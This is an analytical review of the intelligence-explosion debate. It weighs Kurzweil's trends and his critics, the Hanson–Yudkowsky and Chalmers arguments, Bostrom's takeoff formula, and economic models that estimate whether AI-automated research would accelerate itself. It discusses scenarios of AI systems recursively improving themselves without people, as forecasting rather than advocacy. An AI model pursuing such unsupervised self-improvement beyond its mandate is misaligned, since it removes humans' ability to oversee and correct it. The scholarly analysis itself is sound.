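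Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replied that a line cannot be extended when the time axis is logarithmic, and that the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past. This concedes that the milestone chart is useless for forecasting. He also agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but said that its effects do not. Few people noticed when the early Internet went from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, he said, but everyone noticed when it went from 10 million to 80 million. This is a good answer to the objection about the knee of the curve, because a smooth curve can still cross a level that matters to people. Kelly overreached when he called the singularity meaningless, because his argument works against exponential growth, which has no special date, but not against hyperbolic growth, which has one.

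To use the milestones for a proper test, Modis treated them all as equally important, so that a shorter gap meant a bigger change, and fitted two curves. The S-curve predicted the next milestone in 2033. The other curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis (2024) reports in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that he had seen none by 2021.

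This second curve, which he calls exponential, is exponential per milestone, not per year. Each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the one before, so in calendar time the curve is hyperbolic and reaches infinity around 2022. The missing milestones are good evidence against that curve, but not against Kurzweil's much gentler trend in computing.

The count also depends on Modis's judgement, which he has since changed. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, ten years before the date the S-curve gave, and expects the next milestone around 2050. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 events used in the new analysis, and Modis then checked and edited them.

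### Slowing innovation and slowing growth

Two critics measured progress beyond computing. In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, took a list of more than 7,000 important innovations and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and then fell. American patents per person peaked in 1915.

Kurzweil dismissed the list Huebner used as arbitrary, which was a poor reply from someone who relied on lists of milestones himself. A better reply is that the world's population had grown almost fivefold since 1873, so innovation per person could fall a long way without total innovation slowing. Huebner's result fits the later finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity has fallen. It challenges the assumption that more intelligence automatically brings proportionally more progress. But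 it would not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because machines could add researchers far faster than human populations grow.

The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2012 that American growth was fading. Output per hour had grown by about 2.3% a year from 1891 to 1972, and by 1.4% from then until 1996. Computers and the Internet lifted it to 2.5% until 2004, after which it fell to 1.3%. He thought that electricity, running water and the car had changed life more than computers had, and that such changes could happen only once. Passenger travel, for instance, went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet by 1958 and has not got faster since.

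This is strong evidence against extending the law from computing to everything else. Computing became vastly cheaper during the decades Gordon describes, yet overall economic growth did not accelerate. But Gordon's figures, like Huebner's, do not refute the self-improvement argument.

### Doubts about the machines themselves

In the June 2008 special issue of *IEEE Spectrum* on the singularity, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that imagining a future is not evidence that it will happen, citing domed cities and nuclear-powered cars, and that processing power does not magically solve problems. Kurzweil had already agreed in 2001 that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, so the second point applies mainly to people who predict when AI will arrive from hardware alone. That point is also weaker now, because developers later got large improvements by training similar programs with much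 more computing power.

Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot hand-held computer and then turned to brain research, disputed the self-improvement argument. He argued that intelligence comes largely from training and experience, which take time. In his view, a computer that designed faster computers would speed up progress for a while, then hit the same physical limits that human designers would have hit.

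The argument about training is weaker for machines than for people. As Kurzweil noted, his company spent years teaching one computer to recognise speech, and any other computer could then download the result in seconds. Hawkins's argument about limits is better and rules out infinite improvement, but machines could still improve far beyond the human level before they reach a limit.

The last major critic of the period was Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises his argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software requires people to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these by 2045 because of a "complexity brake".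 The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, so understanding slows down.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book. He mainly argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit into the genome. In his earlier reply to Kelly, he had estimated the genome's size at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression. But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. People have studied chess for centuries, for example, even though its rules fit on a page.

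Both men expected the brain to matter more to artificial intelligence than it has. The language models that now write software came from the third route. Developers trained large networks on text without a detailed theory of the brain or a full understanding of the result. The brake on understanding did not stop them from building these models, but it could still slow science in general, including science done by machines. That broader version of the argument resembles Hanson's point that people make the easiest improvements first, and it is the period's most serious objection to an intelligence explosion.

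### What happened to the hardware trend

When Kurzweil wrote his essay, new chips had more transistors and ran faster. Around 2005 clock speeds almost stopped rising, because faster chips produced too much heat. Transistor counts kept growing past the 2019 end date, but nanotubes did not replace silicon. AI developers turned instead to graphics processors, which are silicon chips that do many simple calculations at once.

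In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023. He put that power at 20 million billion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card released in 2022, does about 83 trillion calculations per second at ordinary precision. Kurzweil's figure is nearly 400 times what the card provides per $1,000, or about 50 times if the card uses the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that AI programs can use. But in his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil gave a range of estimates for the brain that went down to 100 trillion, which the card exceeds in 8-bit arithmetic.

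AI progress sped up anyway, mainly because developers bought far more chips. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cost of a given amount of AI computing falls by about 30% a year, while the computing used to train notable models doubles about every five months. At those rates, a dollar buys about six times as much computing after five years, but training a notable model uses about 4,000 times as much. Most of the difference comes from larger budgets and longer training runs. Kurzweil's model included growing spending, but the measure he defended against Modis was computing per dollar.

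The change matters for national research because cheaper chips help laboratories in every country, whereas growth from spending favours whoever can spend the most. Growth from spending is also limited, since budgets cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely.

Better software also drives progress in computing. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is a single, favourable example, but designing algorithms, unlike building a chip factory, is intellectual work that an AI system could in principle take over.

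## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics, 2008 to 2024

Kurzweil's trend lines could not show what would happen once machines took over the research. From 2008, the argument turned to how much a more intelligent machine would help to build the next one, and what might limit this feedback.

### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, which also includes a transcript of a 2011 live debate.

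Yudkowsky thought that a single project could write a program good enough to improve its own design and then pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected something more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates Hanson's view with gears, which led to steam engines and then to railways as different people built on each other's work. On this view, a project that keeps its discoveries secret must make everything else on its own, while its rivals trade and copy from one another.

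Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s developed the computer mouse and other tools partly to make its own engineers better at building tools. The laboratory did not pull ahead of the computer industry, which adopted its ideas. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was incomplete, because a better screen did not improve the engineer's brain. The distinction is fair, but it means that hardly any past invention could count as evidence against Yudkowsky.

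They also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought it was mostly a large stock of particular knowledge, which takes a long time to gather. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few powerful general methods that one team might discover. Today's language models are partial evidence for both views. Their basic design is fairly simple and very general, as Yudkowsky expected, but they learned from text that millions of people wrote. Several companies have also built models of similar ability within months of one another, which seems closer to what Hanson expected. However, none of these models has designed its successor without people, so Yudkowsky's central scenario remains untested.

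If Hanson is right, a country's scientists can keep contributing to a shared stock of inventions and drawing on it, but if Yudkowsky is right, a single project could leave all of them behind. Their dispute depends largely on how much more intelligent a machine becomes by applying its intelligence to AI research. In a 2013 technical report on this question, Yudkowsky called it an open problem.

### Chalmers's three premises

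The philosopher David Chalmers wanted critics to say exactly which step they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then made three claims, each of which holds only if no *defeater* gets in the way:

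1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once they have AI, AI+ will come soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will come soon after.

It follows that AI++ will arrive, again barring a defeater. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to create them. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Prinz (2012) took this time frame to mean that AI++ would not come in the lifetime of anyone now alive. But "within centuries" is an outer limit, and Chalmers gave better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100.

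Chalmers gave two arguments that human-level AI is achievable. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the second argument. Evolution may produce intelligence only by extraordinary luck, and only the planets where it did so have anyone to ask the question. Chalmers later gave the argument from evolution a secondary role.

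The step from AI to AI+ needs what Chalmers called an *extendible* method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because refining it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar problem, because a more exact copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more promising, and developers have improved their models for years by using more data and computing power. A model that only imitates human writing might stall near the level of the writers. But in mathematics and programming, developers can also reward a model for correct answers, and this training has no obvious ceiling at the human level.

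### Does a cleverer machine design a proportionally cleverer one?

The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point.

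Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to this. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. But a small departure from proportionality has a very different effect from a large one:

| Each gain is smaller than the last by | Final level, if the first gain is 10% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times the start |
| 10% | 2.7 times |
| 5% | 7 times |
| 1% | about 17,000 times |
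| 0% | no limit |

If the gain shrinks by 1% with each generation, the series still reaches a hundredfold increase, but after 65 generations instead of 49. Chalmers allowed for this, because his argument needs the thesis to hold only for some class of machines and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. To refute him, critics therefore need to show that returns diminish early or quickly rather than just eventually.

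Chalmers had little evidence that returns to intelligence do not diminish. He observed that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Alan Turing to design a computer rather than "nothing of importance". The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the infancy of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and is not evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement. Turing also had contemporaries who were more intelligent but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability differ. Both objections are sound, and the example shows at most that returns can start high.

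Another objection is that growth which looks exponential on one scale of intelligence can look linear on another, such as a logarithmic one. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made this argument in 2016. He also asked why the human level should be special, according to a summary in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). Yampolskiy points out in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that Walsh did not deny that superhuman AI might come and doubted only the runaway growth. Chalmers had already conceded the point about scales. The human level matters in practice because people currently do the AI research, so a machine that matches them can take over their work, and its owners can then copy the machine.

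Chalmers also restated the argument without the word "intelligence". This version needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that improves with the first, such as science. The link between the two could fail. For example, programs might become very good at writing programs without much changing the work of a country's biologists.

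In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis. He also relayed a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, who could teach better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because every pupil has a human brain with limited capacity. Machines that design other machines can change the brain as well as the lessons, but the parody does show that Good's argument doesn't work without the proportionality thesis.

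Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was that people or machines would choose not to build the next system. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not prevent AI+, because a foreign power might build it first. Vinge had made the same argument about competition. Chalmers also counted shortages of energy and other resources as defeaters. This makes his conclusion weaker than it sounds, because someone who believes that chips or electricity will run short can accept the whole argument and still expect no explosion.

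### Whether the machine has to think

Some philosophers deny that a computer can think. John Searle argued in 1980 that a person could give perfect answers in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols, without understanding any Chinese, and that a computer is in the same position.

Even if Searle is right, the machine's answers are still perfect. If they include the design of a new catalyst, chemists can make it and see whether it works, so a machine with no inner life could still put a research institute out of business. Chalmers therefore measured intelligence purely by behaviour, and Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon likewise argued in 2012 that AI can be built without consciousness.

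The physicist Roger Penrose made an argument that bears more directly on research, because it concerns what machines can do. Gödel's theorem says that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that these statements are true, so their minds cannot be running on such rules. But mathematicians can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, which they may not know for a sufficiently complicated system. Penrose also thought that the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, and Chalmers replied that engineers might build machines that use the same processes. Even if Penrose was right, very little research consists of recognising Gödel's unprovable statements.

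### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the disagreement into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the resistance of the problem, or how much effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that the machine does most of the work, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. The outcome then depends on the resistance:

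| As *I* grows, resistance | Rate of change is proportional to | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/*I* | *I*² | hyperbolic, infinite at a definite date |
| stays constant | *I* | exponential |
| rises as √*I* | √*I* | with the square of time |
| rises as *I* | a constant | a straight line |

Bostrom's best-known example is the hyperbolic case. Before the machine can help, it doubles in ability every 18 months. Once it starts to help, it doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times as able after 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. These figures follow from

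d*I*/d*t* = (ln 2 ÷ 18) × *I*(1 + *I*),

where time is in months, people supply one constant unit of effort, and the machine supplies *I* units, starting at one. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it took months or years. Even this example is only moderate. He thought that one or the other was highly likely.

To explain why resistance to improvement should fall as the machine improves, Bostrom argued that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that each unit of capacity was getting easier to add. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, because research on chips grew about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also objects that adding transistors is not the same as adding intelligence.

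The point about effort weakens the argument less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-millionfold over the same period. By the end, engineers were adding transistors three million times as fast with eighteen times the effort. Each doubling took more work, but the effort per added transistor, which Bostrom's formula uses, fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, and machines supplied effort in proportion to their intelligence, growth would still be hyperbolic. Thorstad's criticism therefore depends on his other point, that growth in transistors is not growth in intelligence.

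Bostrom's smooth curve also leaves no time between one version and the next, a difficulty the philosopher Toby Ord examines in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Improvement that comes in separate generations can reach infinity in finite time only if the total gain is unlimited and the times between generations add up to a finite number, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. If a new model always takes at least a month to train, growth can still be faster than exponential (2, 4, 16, 256 and so on), but it is finite at every date.

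### Chollet on environment and culture

In a 2017 essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that intelligence always works within a body, an environment and a culture, and so is not a property of a single brain. He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body would not do well, and that most people with exceptionally high IQs do not make exceptional discoveries because discoveries also depend on circumstances and on other people's work. In his view, no individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, and if anything does so, it will be a civilisation. Chollet added that science already improves its own tools, yet seems to progress roughly linearly while consuming exponentially more resources.

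This argument is good against a single isolated machine but weaker against machines with access to accumulated human culture. Commentators had raised similar objections with Chalmers, who replied that developers could simply build in a body, an environment and other intelligent systems to interact with. Language models get a large part of human culture from their training text, and their developers can run many copies that work together. The comparison with human IQ also covers only a narrow range of intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees differ much more, and only humans build laboratories, even when the two share an environment.

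Still, reading about an experiment does not produce new data, and models that train repeatedly on their own output tend to get worse unless they receive new information from outside. A program can get such information easily by running code, but in medicine it has to come from patients. If Chollet is right that intelligence depends on its environment, a country's hospitals, instruments and research teams are part of what would make a machine scientist intelligent, and they would keep some of their value after it arrived.

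### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but objects to the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. Even if it doubled every two years, their intelligence would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and warns against extending trends. A famous 1960 paper fitted a hyperbola to world population and projected an infinite number of people in 2026, whereas the actual number is a little over eight billion.

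His next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and argues that replacing human anglers with machines would not make the remaining fish easier to catch. But in the comments on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of his paper, one reader pointed out that progress can speed up even if each doubling is harder than the last, provided that research output grows faster than the difficulty. Yudkowsky's 1996 scenario, for example, still speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much thinking as the last. Whether real AI research meets that condition is an empirical question that the fishing comparison cannot settle.

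Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process's running time can be sped up and one-tenth cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. This correctly rules out infinite speed, but a tenfold speedup would still mean a decade of AI research at the usual pace every year. The objection is much stronger if the fixed part takes up half of the running time, because the limit is then only double speed.

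There are also physical limits. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat, and that new factories cost billions. But as with the limits Hawkins described, intelligence could rise far above the human level before reaching them, because the human brain runs on only about 20 watts and its size was limited by the birth canal. For the next few years, the supply of chips and power stations looks like a more serious constraint than the laws of physics.

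One of Thorstad's objections is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power grew exponentially but performance grew only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but he doubts anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

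How slow this is depends on what a point on the scale represents. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected score ten times the opponent's, and an 800-point lead a hundred times. A steady gain in points is therefore an exponential gain in the odds. Similarly, a system that gets 99% of steps right will finish a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, less than one percentage point higher, it will do so about 90% of the time.

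That reply shows that a benchmark can look flat despite a large practical change, but it does not successfully defend the proportionality thesis. Winning more often at chess is different from being better at designing chess programs. An explosion depends on how much faster AI research goes when a better machine does it, and none of the five fields measures that.

### Copies, and a shorter burst

Computing power can also be used to run more machines instead of a cleverer one. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argue this in a paper answering Thorstad and other critics. In the discussion under *Rebooting the singularity*, the post that announced the paper, a reader objected that doubling ChatGPT's thinking time does not make its results twice as good, and that identical copies are not like new colleagues. Kirk-Giannini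 answered with an imaginary engineer called Ava. Copies of Ava could work on different problems and retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to take less and less talented people. The reader accepted that a few Avas might achieve more than one, but thought that a company staffed entirely by them would be a "groupthink factory" with all her blind spots.

Both have a point, and the answer probably depends on the work. A thousand Avas could test a thousand small changes to a program in parallel. They would be less useful if the field needed an idea that Ava is unlikely to have.

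Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that a short period of self-improvement could still bring changes large enough to matter for safety. Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. They apply much less to a burst that takes machines well past the best human researchers and then fades.

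A reader of the digest of Thorstad's paper asked why explosive growth would need to last more than a few days. The answer in the comments was that a brief acceleration would produce something like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but not a fundamental break in history. That is a reasonable defence of the word "singularity", but for a country deciding what to do with its laboratories, the machines' capability when the growth stops matters more than whether the growth counts as a singularity.

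Chalmers had a fallback of this kind. He wrote that even if machines could never be much cleverer than people, a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years would be far beyond us. But most of the project's money went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and only a small share went to the scientists at Los Alamos. Even if a machine had done the physics in a second, producing the uranium would still have taken years.

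## Economic models of research that speeds itself up

The philosophers who argued about an intelligence explosion had almost no measurements. Economists had spent decades studying the similar question of how much faster technology improves if the number of human researchers doubles. Their models use quantities that are measurable in principle, such as research spending and the rate at which chips improve, instead of intelligence.

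### Ideas that get harder to find

Bloom and colleagues published the best-known measurements of research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined it as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it, and measured effort as spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell about 18-fold, or nearly 7% a year. They also found that research productivity fell in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

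Thorstad cites the extra research effort as an objection to Bostrom, but transistor counts doubled about 21 times while effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings in transistor counts. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply only about a third of a doubling in productivity for each doubling of effort.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of explosive growth across the whole economy. He argued that the outcome depends on how easily computing replaces other inputs. If it replaces them easily, businesses buy more of it as it gets cheaper, until the fastest-improving part of the economy makes up most of the whole. Otherwise, computing shrinks as a share of spending, and the slow-improving parts limit overall growth. Before a singularity, productivity growth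 should accelerate, capital should earn a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative, including the one for productivity. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be many decades away.

These tests are suited to detecting a change that spreads through the whole economy. They would be slow to detect one that began inside a few AI companies, because even a large speed-up in AI research would barely affect national productivity until other industries used the results.

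Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to research in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), treating it as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. As long as people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks limit the overall pace of research, however fast machines do the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago. If machines take over every research task, the human population no longer limits the number of researchers. For some values of the parameters, output in the model then becomes infinite at a definite date.

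### The condition for acceleration

Most later papers start from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do, and let *R* be the research input. Then

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β),

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well extra researchers add up. They partly duplicate each other's work, so with λ = 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only about 52% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same researchers progress at half the rate once *S* has quadrupled.

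For *S* to grow at a steady rate, *R*^λ has to grow as fast as *S*^β. Each doubling of research input then comes with λ/β doublings of software efficiency. We can estimate this ratio, called the *returns to research* (*r*), from past growth in software and research without knowing λ or β separately.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *S*, and

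growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, the threshold would be where each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. Yudkowsky's 1996 sum also stops being finite at that point.

Here are two cases with β = 0.5, in which the first doubling takes a year:

| | λ = 0.6, so *r* = 1.2 | λ = 0.4, so *r* = 0.8 |
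|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | about 7% less time | about 7% more time |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 7.5 years | 14 years |
| Time for all doublings | about 15 years | no limit |

The 7% comes from 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.933, and the 15 years from 1 ÷ (1 − 0.933).

In the long run, one case reaches infinity and the other slows down forever, but over the first ten doublings they differ by less than a factor of two. An *r* below 1 is therefore only moderately reassuring, especially since the starting speed can easily matter more. If a company replaced a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers and cut the time for the first doubling from a year to a month, its software would become a thousand times as efficient in 14 months, even with *r* = 0.8.

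The model must also break down before it reaches infinity, because no software can get unlimited work out of a finite number of chips. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord treats such an infinity as a sign that some factor outside the model will become dominant before that date. He thinks it plausible that progress would speed up while AI takes over the research, settle into a fast exponential once developers can no longer shorten the cycle, and then level off. It might level off well below the best possible mind, for example because neural networks are not the best design or because training data lacks the necessary information.

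Ord also notes that equations like this one describe a growing supply of AI labour rather than growing intelligence. An AI company could use its researchers to make better models as well as cheaper ones, so he regards the economic model as something like a lower bound. He adds that an *r* above 1 today is limited evidence of an explosion, because returns could fall later. Values below 1 could also rise.

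### Estimates of the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known attempt to estimate *r* in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how fast AI software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew, and concluded that software had probably improved faster. They thought the first systems able to do all AI development might therefore produce dramatically better systems within months, using the same chips.

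Others have used different fields and methods. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also writing for Forethought in 2025, used computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues had used chess programs in 2024. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, looked at both vision and language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected these estimates and added his own, based mainly on the falling cost of running language models:

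| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

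Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it, and by a small margin. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on less reliable data and assumptions than most people realise. The table supports this, since small changes in the data would move several estimates across the threshold.

The answer also depends on what counts as research input. AI companies have bought more chips as well as hiring more people, and the chips contributed to the progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore average the growth of all the inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the money goes to researchers, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest to computing, which grows 3.3-fold. Research input then grows about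 threefold a year. The paper lists estimates of software progress that include threefold a year, 1.5-fold for small models and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With threefold growth in research input, these estimates imply that *r* is about 1.0, 0.4 and 2.1 respectively.

Past progress is also an unreliable guide to what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones, so they look impressive partly because developers kept building larger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that the team accounted for a gain in efficiency of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but that only about 2.6-fold of it, or about 9% a year, did not depend on scale. If only gains of this kind continued once the supply of chips stopped growing,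 Tadepalli's estimate of *r* would fall from about 1.1 to about 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic, because developers already have very large models on which to use improvements that need scale.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers, human or artificial, need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing on the final training of its models, with nearly all the rest going to experiments. If software improvements multiplied the researchers but not the experiments they could run, that limit could stop research from speeding itself up.

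Economists describe such shortages with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

Let *L* be research labour and *C* the computing available for experiments, each starting at 1 and each with a share of one half. When the elasticity is 0.5, the standard production function with a constant elasticity becomes

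research output = 1 ÷ (½/*L* + ½/*C*).

Output starts at 1. If *L* becomes infinite while *C* stays at 1, the term ½/*L* disappears and output rises to 2. Unlimited research labour can therefore at most double the output. The limit rises very quickly as the elasticity gets closer to 1:

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the research labour | Output with unlimited research labour |
|---|---|---|
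| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, a fixed supply of computing eventually stops research from accelerating. At 0.9, this might happen too late to matter much, while at 0.5 research would hardly accelerate at all.

People who expect an explosion reply that the elasticity in AI research may be close to 1, which would remove the ceiling. But with an elasticity of 1 and equal shares, a fourfold increase in AI researchers only doubles research output. The growth rate of *S* then varies as *S*^(λ/2−β), so acceleration requires *r* to be above 2 instead of 1. Every central estimate of *r* in the table is below 2.

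They also reply that better researchers learn more from the same computing power. A good researcher can choose the experiment most likely to be informative, find the bugs before running it, run it on a small model and stop it early if it is failing. More efficient software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need. If each doubling of *S* doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments the chips could run, research output would double too, whatever the elasticity, and the threshold would return to 1.

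This is the better reply, but it assumes that experiments using little computing power are informative about the newest models. If developers can learn what they need only by training a model that uses all their chips, more efficient software improves that experiment but does not let them run a second one alongside it. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question by studying how AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing as prices changed. Their estimates ranged from staff and computing being needed in fixed proportions to each easily replacing the other, depending largely on whether they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the newest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

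The same arithmetic applies to laboratory experiments in other sciences, where better software does less to make each experiment cheaper.

### Weak links

Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for the slow but essential tasks that hold back a whole process. In a 2026 working paper on past automation and AI, he and Christopher Tonetti argue that weak links would limit a growth explosion. In their projections, automation speeds up economic growth only gradually, over decades, because people still do some of the essential work.

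Tasks that AI cannot do hold back research less if people can move to them. Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, and AI does nine-tenths of the tasks infinitely fast. If the human researchers stay in their old jobs, total output rises tenfold. If they all move to the remaining tenth, each of those tasks gets ten times as many people and total output rises a hundredfold. In practice, the gain would probably fall between these figures, because a programmer cannot easily become an expert in chip design, and some tasks do not go faster with ten times the staff.

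Tadepalli's model focuses on what happens as the remaining tasks disappear. He objects to treating research as one pool of effort, because that would imply enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work a unit of computing does on those tasks.

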